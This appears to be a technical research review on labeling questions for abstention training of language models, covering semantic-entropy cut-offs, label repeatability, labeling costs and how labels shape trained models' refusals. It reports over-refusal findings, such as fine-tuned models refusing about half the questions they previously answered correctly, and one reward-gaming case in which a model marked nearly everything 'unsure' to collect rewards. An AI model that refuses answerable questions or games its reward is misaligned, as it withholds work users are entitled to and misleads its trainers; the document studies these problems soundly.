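The researchers used these labels to train probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its entropy will be high. Probes trained on the best split did slightly better than probes trained on an even split. This is evidence about detection, and the choice of split might have a different effect when a model is trained to refuse.

The published formula in *KA2L* makes its cut-off almost constant, although the paper calls it "dynamic". The formula chooses the τ that minimizes the squared difference between each score and its label, with 0 for known and 1 for unknown. A score is closer to 1 than to 0 whenever it exceeds 0.5, so the best τ gives the same labels as a cut-off of about 0.5 nats on any dataset. With ten samples, a question is labeled known if at most one answer differs from the rest.

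The researchers also moved this cut-off by up to 0.20 in either direction and retrained their classifier of known and unknown questions each time. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, from 0.885 to 0.854 on TriviaQA. Some of that stability is probably due to the gap between 0.33 and 0.50, since a small shift inside it changes no labels.

### Measuring the flip rate

A trainer can measure how well labels repeat by labeling about 1,000 questions from the dataset twice, with fresh samples and identical settings. The flip rate is the share of questions whose label changes. Drawing twenty answers per question and randomly splitting them into two batches of ten works just as well, since the draws are independent. The program should cluster each batch separately.

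The flip rate can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions get "abstain" in each run, and only 20 of them are the same questions. The flip rate is 6%, which sounds good, but 30 of the 50 "abstain" labels didn't repeat. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions with the same label both times, and p_e is the share that would match by chance if two unrelated labelings had the same label totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. In this example p_o is 0.94, p_e is 0.905, and kappa is only 0.37.

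The trainer then repeats the comparison with one setting changed. The counts below are invented to show how to read the results. Each row compares the same first run (N = 10, T = 1.0, τ = 0.75) with a different second run.

| Second run (invented counts) | "Answer" both times | "Answer", then "abstain" | "Abstain", then "answer" | "Abstain" both times | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
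| Same settings | 610 | 58 | 52 | 280 | 11.0% | 0.75 |
| T = 0.7 | 650 | 18 | 132 | 200 | 15.0% | 0.63 |
| T = 0.7, τ reset to mark about a third | 605 | 63 | 61 | 271 | 12.4% | 0.72 |
| New prompt | 545 | 123 | 85 | 247 | 20.8% | 0.54 |

The 11.0% in the top row is the baseline, because random sampling alone produces it. The lower temperature raises the flip rate by only four points, but nearly all the flips now go from "abstain" to "answer", a sign that entropy has generally fallen. Resetting the cut-off removes most of this imbalance and brings the flip rate back to about the baseline. The new prompt nearly doubles the flip rate, with many flips in both directions. The questions' order by entropy has therefore changed, so no new cut-off would restore the old labels.

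With 1,000 questions, a flip rate of 11% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the gap between 11.0% and 12.4% could easily be due to chance. With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, and even the effect of the lower temperature would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The same two batches can also help choose the cut-off. The trainer can recompute the flip rate and kappa for each candidate cut-off without sampling again, and favor one that few questions score near. High repeatability doesn't mean that the labels are right.

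Some flips come from clustering rather than from the model, because comparing the answers in a different order can produce different clusters. The trainer can measure this by shuffling the same ten answers, clustering them again and counting the flips.

Two of the example questions in *KA2L* suggest that clustering can affect entropy a lot. Both are in a group with entropies of about 1.3 to 1.7, which *KA2L* presents as the boundary of the model's knowledge. For the team with the most Super Bowl wins, the paper counts seven answers naming the Pittsburgh Steelers "incl. variations", two naming Tom Brady and one naming the Green Bay Packers, which gives an entropy of 0.80. For the main components of the atmosphere, it counts nine matching answers and one other, which gives 0.33. The most likely explanation for the higher reported entropies is that the entailment model put variations of the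 same answer in separate clusters. A better entailment model might fix such labels.

### What to do with questions near the cut-off

A question can be called borderline if moving a single answer to a different cluster would change its label. With ten samples and τ = 0.75, the only "answer" batches that are not borderline are the unanimous ones and the 9–1 splits. Splits of 8–2, 8–1–1, 7–3, 6–4 and 5–5 are labeled "answer" but are one move away from "abstain". The "abstain" splits that are one move away from "answer" are 7–2–1, 7–1–1–1, 6–3–1 and 5–4–1.

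The trainer can draw more answers only for questions near the cut-off, though the closest ones can need hundreds. This works better when the cut-off is based on the share of answers that agree than on entropy, because the strictness of an entropy cut-off changes with the number of answers drawn.

Alternatively, the trainer can drop borderline questions from the training set. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found that labeling by correctness often gives opposite labels to questions whose internal representations in the model are nearly identical, and argue that these conflicting examples cause over-refusal. Their filter uses an answer key to separate the questions the model tends to get right from the rest. It keeps the questions with the most consistent answers from the first group and those with the least consistent answers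 from the second. A question that the model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten would probably be dropped, because its answers are consistent.

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models trained to refuse. They also started from an answer key, which they used to train a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The probe could barely classify questions close to its decision boundary, with an AUROC below 0.6 for the nearest tenth. The team then fine-tuned on the 25% of the remaining questions farthest from the boundary.

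The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each score combines how well the trained model still answers questions it got right before training with how well it refuses the others. A perfect score is 100.

| Questions used for fine-tuning | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
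| All right or all wrong in ten samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| No filter | 75.0 | 58.7 |

Filtering helped, but less than the term "gray zone" might suggest. On TriviaQA, fine-tuning on the most doubtful quarter scored only about two points lower than using no filter. Filtering too hard did more harm, and keeping only the 6.25% farthest from the cut-off lowered the score to 68.1. Keeping 50% gave 75.6 and keeping 75% gave 75.4. The 25% setting was the best of five on the same test questions that the main results use, so its lead may be slightly overstated.

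For a trainer who already has sampled answers, the most relevant row is the one that keeps questions with ten right or ten wrong answers. An and colleagues describe this sampling filter as inferior to theirs. The version of their filter in the table, which uses the model's activations before it answers, is better. But a second version, which uses activations after the answer, scored 75.6 on TriviaQA, below the sampling filter's 76.2, and tied with it on NQ. All of these labels come from an answer key, however, and a filter based on agreement alone would let consistent errors through.

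A drop zone can also remove the whole dataset. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) uses "answer", "abstain" and "drop" labels to train a model to refuse when compression of its stored input has removed the evidence for an answer. It scores each question by the share of the evidence that survives and drops those scoring from 0.3 up to 0.8. In one setting, all 50 test examples fell in that range, which left nothing to train on. With agreement labels, the trainer should count the questions in the drop zone and check the balance of the two labels outside it before discarding anything.

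*Semantic Entropy Probes* found that dropping questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy mildly improved its probes for long answers but was unnecessary for Llama-3-70B.

Soft labels keep borderline questions in the training data but express the doubt about their labels, for example by including a question seven times with its answer and three times with "I don't know". The best support for them comes from classifiers. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that a classifier's uncertainty tracked the true ambiguity of items more closely when it was trained on each item's full label distribution than when it was trained with label smoothing, which adds the same amount of doubt to every item (correlation 0.58 versus 0.42). *Semantic Entropy Probes* found no improvement in early tests of soft labels.

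Soft labels have a further drawback for abstention training. A model that has learned to decline a question 30% of the time will nearly always answer it at a temperature near zero, because sampling then strongly favors the most probable reply. Soft labels therefore move the cut-off from the training set to the moment of use, where it is roughly 50%.

Even a label that repeats perfectly can become outdated during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It improved on 69% of the questions where it had given the right option a probability below 0.5. Not all of those would cross a cut-off, but some "I don't know" targets will be wrong for the trained model. Zhu and colleagues therefore remove a question from the "abstain" set if this trial fine-tuning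 makes the model better at it.

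## What labeling a large dataset costs and how to cut it

Drawing extra answers near the cut-off, or sampling ten paraphrases of every question, is cheap for one question but may not be for a whole training set. The cost comes from the prompt tokens, the answer tokens, and the entailment calls that group the answers by meaning.

### The formula

For Q questions:

cost = Q × [P·c_in + (N + 1)·L·c_out + C·j]

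P is the length of the prompt and L the average length of an answer, both in tokens. A token costs c_in to read and c_out to write. C is the number of entailment calls per question, and each call costs j. The extra 1 in N + 1 is the standard response.

The cost of sampling grows in proportion to N, but the cost of judging can grow with N². Comparing two answers takes two calls, one for each direction, so a question can need up to N(N − 1) calls, which is 20 at N = 5, 90 at N = 10 and 380 at N = 20. A question needs that many only if all its answers differ or the software compares every pair. The usual clustering program compares each answer only with the first member of each cluster, so ten matching answers take 18 calls. The Canberra batch, with clusters of 7, 2 and 1, takes between 22 and 46, depending on the order of the answers.

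### A budget for 100,000 questions

With N = 10 and 30-token answers, the model writes 30 million tokens of sampled answers and another 3 million of standard responses. The clustering program makes between 1.8 million and 9 million entailment calls. (SliCK, for comparison, took more than 15 million model calls.)

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) measured the cost of semantic entropy on eight open-weight models from a hosted service, at list prices of 11 November 2026. The cost per 1,000 questions was $0.212 at N = 3, $0.354 at N = 5 and $0.708 at N = 10. These figures cover only sampling, because the program grouped answers by direct comparison and needed no entailment model.

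The same test gives stand-in prices for judging. A single call cost about $0.07 per 1,000 on average, and about $0.02 per 1,000 to the cheapest models. If an entailment call costs about the same as one of these, the budget looks like this:

| Part of the job | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard responses | 3 million tokens | $7 |
| Sampled answers | 30 million tokens | $71 |
| Judging, if every batch is unanimous | 1.8 million calls | $36 to $126 |
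| Judging, if no two answers match | 9 million calls | $180 to $630 |

This is a rough guide, since answers and judging prompts vary in length, but it shows that judging can easily cost more than sampling. If a sampled answer costs a, judging costs more whenever C·j exceeds N·a. For ten answers that all differ, this happens when an answer costs less than nine times as much as a judgment. For ten answers that all agree, it happens when an answer costs less than 1.8 times as much. With the cheapest judge in the table, the two costs are equal at about 35 calls per question.

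A large judge with a long prompt takes more compute. The entailment prompt that Tjandra and colleagues wrote for Llama-3-70B-Instruct contains worked examples and is about 650 tokens long. Over nine million calls, the judge would read almost six billion tokens to judge 30 million tokens.

When a small judge runs on the trainer's own hardware, generating the answers takes most of the running time. Lamb and colleagues explain that the model has to produce an answer's tokens one after another, whereas a small entailment model can process many pairs at once. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports timings that support this. For all six models tested, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and on three sets of questions, semantic entropy took only 2.5% to 8.4% longer than an entropy computed from token probabilities, which needs sampled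 answers but no entailment calls.

For someone with one GPU, time may matter more than money. Ciosek and colleagues report that generating their answers took more than a week on a single A100, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on a CPU. If that week covered all three of their models and all four datasets, they generated 1.2 million answers, or about two per second. At that speed, the million sampled answers in this budget would take about six days. Software that serves many requests at once should be considerably faster.

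### Savings that leave the labels alone

All ten answers to a question start from the same prompt, so the software can process it once and reuse the intermediate results (the key-value cache). The short-answer prompt of Tjandra and colleagues has five worked examples and is about 150 tokens long, which is longer than ten one-word answers combined. Processing it again for every answer would mean processing 150 million prompt tokens over the dataset instead of 15 million. Sampling one answer to each of ten paraphrases saves less, because the paraphrased prompts share only the text before the question.

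The program can merge identical answers to the same question before calling the judge, since they mean the same thing. If the ten Canberra answers contain six distinct strings, as in the earlier example, the maximum number of judge calls for that question falls from 90 to 30. Merging also prevents the clustering bug that Ciosek and colleagues fixed, which arose because the entailment model sometimes failed to match an answer with itself.

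If the first call for a pair finds no entailment, the program can skip the second call, which checks the other direction. For ten answers that all differ, this can halve the number of calls.

Ten full-sentence answers to a question often begin the same way, for example with "The capital of Brazil is". The model's probabilities for the next word depend only on the text so far, so the software can store them and sample from them again when another answer begins the same way. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built on this idea. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than 70% of pairs of answers shared a beginning. The full pipeline skipped 50% to 67% of the token computations and ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast. On one H100 GPU, the time for what appear to be 400 TriviaQA questions fell from 1,778 to 627 seconds. At the same rates, 100,000 questions would take 1.8 days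 instead of 5.1.

Reusing stored probabilities leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, and it accounted for 56.9 of the 66.8 percentage points of skipped computation in the paper's breakdown. The rest came from two approximations that can change the sampling distribution. Annealed decoding lowers the temperature on words that seem unimportant. Hard decoding reuses a stored word without sampling if it is the model's top choice and has a probability above 0.8.

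Hard decoding is a bad idea for labeling because it inflates agreement between samples. Suppose the model answers Canberra with probability 0.85 and Sydney with 0.15, in one token each. Ten ordinary samples all agree 20% of the time. With hard decoding, if the first answer is Canberra, the other nine are too, so at least 85% of batches are unanimous. The average AUROC over several detection methods hardly changed under the full pipeline, but as with temperature, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable labels. A trainer should turn both approximations off and keep the exact reuse. Reuse takes memory to store the answers, and it probably saves less at T = 1 than at the T = 0.8 used in the tests, because answers diverge sooner at higher temperatures.

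### A cheaper judge

Replacing a 70-billion-parameter judge with DeBERTa saves the most money in the table above, but it can make the labels worse. In the training results of Tjandra and colleagues, the large judge's labels gave clearly better models only for full-sentence answers. That gap persisted on datasets the models had not trained on (an accuracy-engagement distance of 0.406 against 0.432, where lower is better). So a large judge looks worth paying for only when the answers are full sentences.

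A compromise is to have the small model judge every batch and send the large model only those the small model splits into several clusters. This makes sense if the small model usually errs by missing matches between answers, as one survey found for short answers. I know of no published test of this approach, but a trainer could try it on a few hundred questions.

Embeddings take even less compute. A program turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose vectors are close. *HEDGE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that this takes N passes through a model plus trivial arithmetic, instead of about N² entailment calls. *Embedding Trust* (2025) adds that entailment models are harder to run in parallel because they read pairs of texts. But answers with similar vectors can differ in meaning, such as dates that differ only in the year.

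The right choice also depends on the kind of answer. For long texts, *AGSC* (2026) found that pairwise entailment can become the bottleneck instead of generation. For function calls, where a model outputs a command for other software, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports that entailment added hours of processing and gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact string matching. That result comes from one model and one dataset, but the problem is general because entailment is the wrong test for structured output.

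### Predicting the entropy without sampling

The trainer can also sample answers for part of the dataset and predict the labels for the rest with the probes from *Semantic Entropy Probes*. These probes are classifiers trained on entropies computed from ten answers per question at T = 1. One version reads the activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes an answer. Sampling answers for 10,000 questions and labeling the other 90,000 with a probe would cut the compute spent on sampling by about 90%.

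The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. If a probe's scores for high-entropy and low-entropy questions follow bell curves of equal width and the two groups are the same size, 12% of the probe's labels differ from the ten-sample labels at an AUROC of 0.95, 18% at 0.9 and 36% at 0.7.

Some of the high scores may also be misleading. On BioASQ, the probes did very well even when they read the model's early layers. The researchers suspect the probes were recognising yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they have few possible answers. If so, a trainer who used such a probe would partly be labeling questions by their format.

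Probes detected wrong answers less well than the ten samples they imitate, but on datasets they had not seen, they beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 10 points of AUROC. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines an entropy probe with a correctness probe, which again requires an answer key. For abstention labels, it is probably safest to use a probe to label only the questions it scores as easy, and to sample the rest.

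### Spending more samples on harder questions

Ciosek and colleagues keep sampling but let the number of answers vary. After each new answer, their method updates a belief about the true shares of the meanings. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one. If c_j of the N answers so far have meaning j, and K meanings are possible, the belief is

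Dirichlet(α + c₁, …, α + c_K)

The constant α, which they set to 0.5, acts like half an answer already counted for every meaning. Each possible set of shares has its own entropy, so the belief implies an average entropy and a variance around it. The average has an exact formula, in which ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function):

E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ (α + c_j)/(Kα + N) · ψ(α + c_j + 1), summed over the K meanings

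For the 7, 2, 1 split with K = 3, this gives an average of 0.80 nats with a standard deviation of 0.17. If a second batch doubled the counts to 14, 4 and 2, the average would stay at 0.80 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.14.

The counts alone don't identify easy questions, however. Ten matching answers with K = 3 give an average entropy of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is larger than for the 7, 2, 1 split. The method therefore also uses the probability the model gave to each sampled string. If the model wrote "Canberra" with a probability of 0.97, that meaning must have a share of at least 0.97. The entropy then can't exceed 0.16 however the other two meanings divide the rest, so one answer is nearly enough. Ciosek and colleagues call this conditioning key to their results. It probably helps less with full sentences, since any one wording has a low probability.

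K is unknown in practice, so the method averages over plausible values. The researchers learned these values from 200 questions with 100 answers each, which adds 20,000 answers to a job of a million.

Sampling should stop once the variance of the entropy falls below the limit γ, but the rule printed in both the paper's text and its pseudocode is to continue until the variance is above γ. This must be a slip, because the paper also explains that a larger γ means accepting a worse estimate and drawing fewer answers, which is true only if sampling stops below γ. Anyone copying the printed rule would stop sampling on the questions with the most uncertain estimates.

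The adaptive version matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues with, on average, 59% of the samples they used. For the 100,000-question budget, that would cut the sampled answers from 1 million to about 590,000. This is evidence about detection, and the rule isn't ideal for labeling because it tries to estimate every entropy equally well. With a cut-off of 0.75, a question with an entropy of 2.0 ± 0.3 can already be labeled, while one at 0.80 ± 0.17 needs more answers.

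### Stopping once the label is settled

A simpler rule is to stop sampling when the remaining answers can't change the label. Suppose a question is labeled "answer" if at least six of its ten sampled answers match the standard response. Sampling can stop after six matches, which settle the label as "answer", or after five mismatches, which settle it as "abstain" because six matches are no longer possible. Statisticians call this curtailment, and it produces the same labels as sampling all ten answers.

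Corlay and Enttsel (2026), in *How Many Posterior Samples?*, prove this for any rule with a fixed budget and give the expected number of samples. With k_n matches after n answers and r matches required, it is

E[answers drawn] = Σ Pr(k_n < r ≤ k_n + N − n), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Each term is the probability that the label is still open after n answers. With r = 6 and N = 10:

| True share matching the standard response | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
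|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers drawn | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

On the made-up dataset used earlier to compare AUROC with label stability, the average is 7.2 answers per question, a saving of 28%. Corlay and Enttsel saved up to 62% in an experiment that classified images of handwritten digits from partial measurements. They required 0.9 of the 32 samples to match, so a few mismatches were enough to settle most cases.

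Stopping early saves less with an entropy cut-off. At τ = 0.75 and N = 10, matching answers settle the label only once there are eight, because seven could still become a 7, 1, 1, 1 split, which exceeds the cut-off. The label is settled as "abstain" as soon as four different meanings appear. GPUs work best on large batches, so it is practical to sample in rounds, for example six answers to every question and then more only for questions whose labels are still undecided.

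The trainer can save more by accepting a small risk of a different label. *Adaptive-consistency* methods do this when choosing a final answer. The method in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) stops sampling when the leading answer is likely to stay ahead, and on one reasoning task it used 7.9 times fewer samples without losing accuracy. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates the probability of staying ahead as the chance that a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) variable exceeds one half, where v₁ and v₂ are the counts of the top two answers.

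That test doesn't suit an abstention label, because an answer can lead with a share of only 0.4. The rule can be adapted by counting all the other answers in v₂ and replacing one half with the cut-off. After five matches and no mismatches, the probability that the true share is above a cut-off of 0.6 is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. Checking after every answer creates repeated chances to stop too soon, so the error rate can be higher than 5%. Corlay and Enttsel correct for this by calibrating the whole sequence of checks. In one example, their rule drew 45 samples on average, compared with 64 for a curtailed fixed batch at matched error rates.

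### Three calls instead of ten

Chejarla's cheaper method for detecting errors compares a model's most probable answer with its answer to a differently arranged prompt and with the answer of a similar-sized model from another family. These three calls cost $0.208 per 1,000 questions and detected errors with an AUROC of 0.852, while semantic entropy with ten samples cost $0.708 and reached 0.829. Comparing the answer with one extra sample from the same model at T = 0.8 was the weakest design, because a model's own samples tend to repeat its mistakes.

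The labeling rule "answer if all three agree" would have accepted 70% of the answers, including 16% of the wrong ones. It can catch some consistent errors that resampling would never catch. But it labels a question "abstain" when the model being trained is right and the other model is wrong, which teaches the model being trained to refuse too often. Nobody seems to have trained a model on such labels.

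### More questions or more answers per question

A trainer who samples 100,000 answers can label 20,000 questions with five answers each, 10,000 with ten or 5,000 with twenty. The table uses the same made-up mix of questions and a cut-off of 60% agreement with the standard response. A label counts as wrong if it differs from the one that unlimited sampling would give.

| Design | Most entailment calls | Wrong labels | Worth this many clean labels |
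|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 questions, N = 5 | 400,000 | 12.7% | 11,100 |
| 10,000 questions, N = 10 | 900,000 | 10.9% | 6,100 |
| 5,000 questions, N = 20 | 1.9 million | 9.6% | 3,300 |

The last column relies on a classical result in learning theory. If a share ρ of the labels flips at random, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples as it would with clean labels. By this estimate, sampling five answers per question is clearly the better choice, because quadrupling N removes only a quarter of the wrong labels.

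But the flips here aren't random, because the extra errors at N = 5 all come from questions with a true share of 0.30, on which the model's usual answer is wrong. With five samples, 16% of those questions are labeled "answer", compared with 5% with ten samples and 0.5% with twenty. In the largest design, about 650 wrong answers become training targets this way, compared with 95 in the middle one. Entropy estimates from small batches are also too low on average, so a trainer who uses an entropy cut-off at N = 5 should consider the bias-corrected estimators that McCabe and colleagues compare, which need no extra model calls.

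Fine-tuning experiments show only indirectly how much label noise is tolerable. Systematic errors clearly hurt when Tjandra and colleagues trained on string-counting labels for full sentences. Random errors near the cut-off may matter less, since An, Lou and colleagues lost only about two points on TriviaQA when they trained on their most doubtful questions.

Tjandra and colleagues suspect that 2,000 questions per dataset were too few, which is a reason to label more questions rather than sample more answers to each. They also report that their models never fit the training labels exactly, and attribute this to the small number of weights they adjusted. Noisy labels could have the same effect if similar questions carry opposite labels. No published experiment has fixed the total number of answers and varied the number per question.

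Curtailment reduces the average to 7.2 answers per question, so the same 100,000 answers label about 13,800 questions instead of 10,000, and every label is the same as it would be with ten answers. There is still a trade-off between labeling more questions and sampling more answers for each one.

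## How these settings affect the trained model's refusals

Whether cleaner labels are worth producing depends on what a model learns from them, which only a training run can measure. A few papers train a model several times with different labels, changing the cut-off, the entailment model, the form of the target or, in reinforcement learning, the sample count. None changed the temperature alone or the labeling prompt alone.

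### A score that counts refusals

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor guide, because a model can raise it by refusing nearly everything. Tjandra and colleagues use the accuracy-engagement distance instead. If a model faces D questions, answers C of them correctly and I of them wrongly, and refuses the rest, the distance is

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

Lower is better, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.71. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the formula and the results all treat a low distance as good.)

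Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, for a distance of 0.40. If training makes it refuse 20 of the 40 it got wrong and 5 of the 60 it got right, the distance falls to 0.35. If it refuses 35 of the wrong ones and 25 of the right ones, the distance rises to 0.46, which is worse than with no training, although 88% of the answers it still gives are correct.

### Nine cut-offs and one temperature

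Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction of up to 30.1% in hallucination rates. This figure is the drop in average distance on long answers from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U to 0.364 with semantic-entropy labels from the larger entailment model. The distance depends on refusals as well as hallucinations. R-Tuning-U also did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.380, and the reduction from that score is 4%.

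Most of that 4% comes from one dataset. These are the distances for long answers when the training and test questions come from the same source:

| Questions | Untrained | Semantic-entropy labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.202 | 0.187 |
| BioASQ | 0.354 | 0.353 |
| NQ | 0.426 | 0.418 |
| SQuAD | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ combined | 0.328 | 0.319 |

A model that never refuses has a distance equal to its error rate, so the untrained model was probably wrong on nearly 60% of the SQuAD questions and 20% of the TriviaQA ones. Refusing can help more where the model is often wrong, while refusals learned on other datasets can do harm where it is usually right. For example, training on BioASQ, NQ or SQuAD raised the distance on long TriviaQA answers from 0.192 to between 0.210 and 0.223.

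The way the cut-off was chosen makes the results in the table look slightly better than they should. For each kind of label with a cut-off, the table reports the best of nine models, one trained at each cut-off, and the same validation questions were used to pick that model and to measure its distance. The labels from an answer key had no cut-off to tune, so only one model was trained on them. The results on other datasets are less affected by this selection, with averages for long answers of 0.406 for semantic entropy, 0.438 for the answer key and 0.425 for the untrained model.

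They also plotted how many right and wrong answers the models gave at every cut-off. These plots separate the effect of the cut-off from the effect of label quality, which a single score combines. Changing the cut-off moves a model along a trade-off between giving wrong answers and refusing questions it could have got right, while better labels improve the trade-off itself. Labels from the larger entailment model gave the best trade-off for long answers, but no kind of label was consistently best for short answers.

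Every run, including those in the appendices, used a sample count of ten and a temperature of 1.0. The published tables don't list which cut-offs performed best.

### Cut-offs on the share of correct answers

Two other groups sampled ten answers per question but scored them against an answer key instead of against each other. Their results still show how the cut-off affects a trained model.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, labeled a TriviaQA question "answer" only if the number of correct answers among ten samples met a cut-off. They made a separate training set for each of ten cut-offs and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set. As the cut-off rose, the trained model refused more often and gave fewer correct answers.

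Their main score, the truthful rate, rose with the cut-off. This rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly plus the share it refused that the test set marks as unknown. If the test set uses the same cut-off as the training labels, some of the rise is automatic, because a stricter cut-off makes more refusals count as truthful even if the model behaves the same.

At the strictest cut-off, which requires all ten answers to be correct, the truthful rate was 74.8%. A model that refused everything would have scored 55.0%. The trained model refused 43% of the test questions that the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten.

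They then kept the questions and the training method but took the labels from two other models of similar size:

| Source of the labels | Right answer | Refused, marked unknown | Refused, marked known | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

The model trained on the Baichuan labels refused nine questions in ten. Cheng and colleagues point out that the borrowed training sets contained many more "I don't know" targets, so the experiment changed both which questions got that target and how many did. The result is still a reason for caution when labeling questions by comparing the model with another one.

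The same paper describes a way to put off choosing the cut-off until after training. The researchers combined the training sets for all the cut-offs and added a confidence level from 0 to 1 before each question to show which set it came from. Users can then change that number to make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. The model's truthful rate was 75.9%, about the same as that of the model trained only at the strictest cut-off.

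Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama-2-13B-Chat and labeled a question "answer" if at least one was correct. They also tried soft labels on the same samples, making each sampled answer its own training example, keeping the correct answers and replacing the wrong ones with a refusal.

| | One correct answer is enough | Soft labels |
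|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the questions it couldn't answer (TriviaQA) | 47.7% | 67.7% |
| Refused, of the questions it used to get right (TriviaQA) | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Refused, of the questions it couldn't answer (NQ subset) | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| Refused, of the questions it used to get right (NQ subset) | 9.8% | 24.4% |

Yang and colleagues prefer the soft labels because they score higher on average across the two kinds of question, but the test doesn't show that softness is the reason. They tested at T = 0, where soft labels act like a cut-off of about 0.5, so the comparison is closer to a cut-off of 0.5 against one of 0.1. Refusals went up on both kinds of question, as they would with a stricter cut-off. The soft version also had ten times as many training examples. A run with a hard cut-off of 0.5 would help separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

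### Changing the sample count during reinforcement learning

An and Xu ran the only published training sweep over the sample count, using their method FiSCORE, which has no separate labeling step. During training, the model writes G answers to each question, and how much those answers agree determines whether each "sure" or "unsure" mark earns a reward. An answer that matches the reference earns a separate reward with four times the weight, and correct formatting earns a smaller one.

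They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different values of G and tested it on TriviaQA. Accuracy and a combined score for answering and abstaining well both rose with G up to ten, after which the gains were negligible. This looks like support for the usual ten samples, but G changes three things at once:

- Agreement estimates become less noisy as G grows, which is the effect a trainer would want to isolate.
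- The training update changes. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a larger group gives steadier updates and more answers to learn from.
- The cut-off moves, because half of an odd number rounds up, to three of five but only five of ten.

A cleaner version of the experiment would generate twenty answers per question and use all of them for the update, but compute agreement from a random five, ten or twenty of them, keeping the cut-off at 60%.

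The choice of training questions probably made the sample count matter more than it would in ordinary labeling. An and Xu removed every question with a semantic entropy below 1. If they used ten samples and natural logarithms, the largest cluster for each remaining question held at most six answers, because even the most varied split with seven matching answers (7, 1, 1, 1) has an entropy of only 0.94. The filter would therefore have removed all the questions the model answers consistently, whose labels barely depend on the sample count when the cut-off is five.

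They also tried removing the reward for correct answers, leaving only the rewards for agreement and formatting. The model then marked almost everything "unsure", because it could earn the reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure". Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, since the trainer fixes the labels before training starts and the model can't change them by answering differently.

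### Over-refusal on new kinds of question

As a baseline for their own method, An and Xu fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on semantic-entropy labels for ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, following the recipe of Tjandra and colleagues. Training lowered the share of correct answers on ParaRel only from 48.8% to 45.9%. The share fell much further on other datasets, from 68.4% to 24.0% on TriviaQA, from 37.1% to 9.4% on NQ, and from 65.3% to 9.2% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

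These figures count refusals as failures, so they don't show how much of the loss is over-refusal. The paper's other scores make it possible to work that out approximately. The last column covers only the TriviaQA questions that the model got right before training, and gives the share of them that it now refuses:

| Training | Correct answers, of all TriviaQA questions | Refused, of the questions it used to get right |
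|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | |
| Supervised, semantic-entropy labels | 24.0% | about 55% |
| Supervised, answer-key labels | 26.3% | about 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, semantic-entropy labels | 47.3% | about 20% |
| FiSCORE | 61.7% | about 5% |

Models trained on labels from an answer key over-refused almost as much as models trained on labels from agreement, so noisy agreement estimates can't be the main cause of over-refusal. With the same semantic-entropy labels, reinforcement learning kept about twice as many correct answers as supervised fine-tuning, although part of that difference may come from the output format. The reinforcement-learning models answer before stating their confidence, while the supervised models decide whether to refuse before answering.

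These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tjandra and colleagues, who used the same starting model. When they trained it on short answers from other datasets and tested it on TriviaQA, the distance was 0.246 to 0.252, compared with 0.253 before training. The supervised semantic-entropy model in the table above would have a distance of about 0.55, compared with 0.32 before training. The two groups trained on different questions. Tjandra and colleagues chose their cut-off using validation questions, while An and Xu's description of their baseline gives no cut-off value. An and Xu tested their supervised models with a prompt in which three of the six worked examples were refusals. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and a badly placed cut-off seems a likely contributor.

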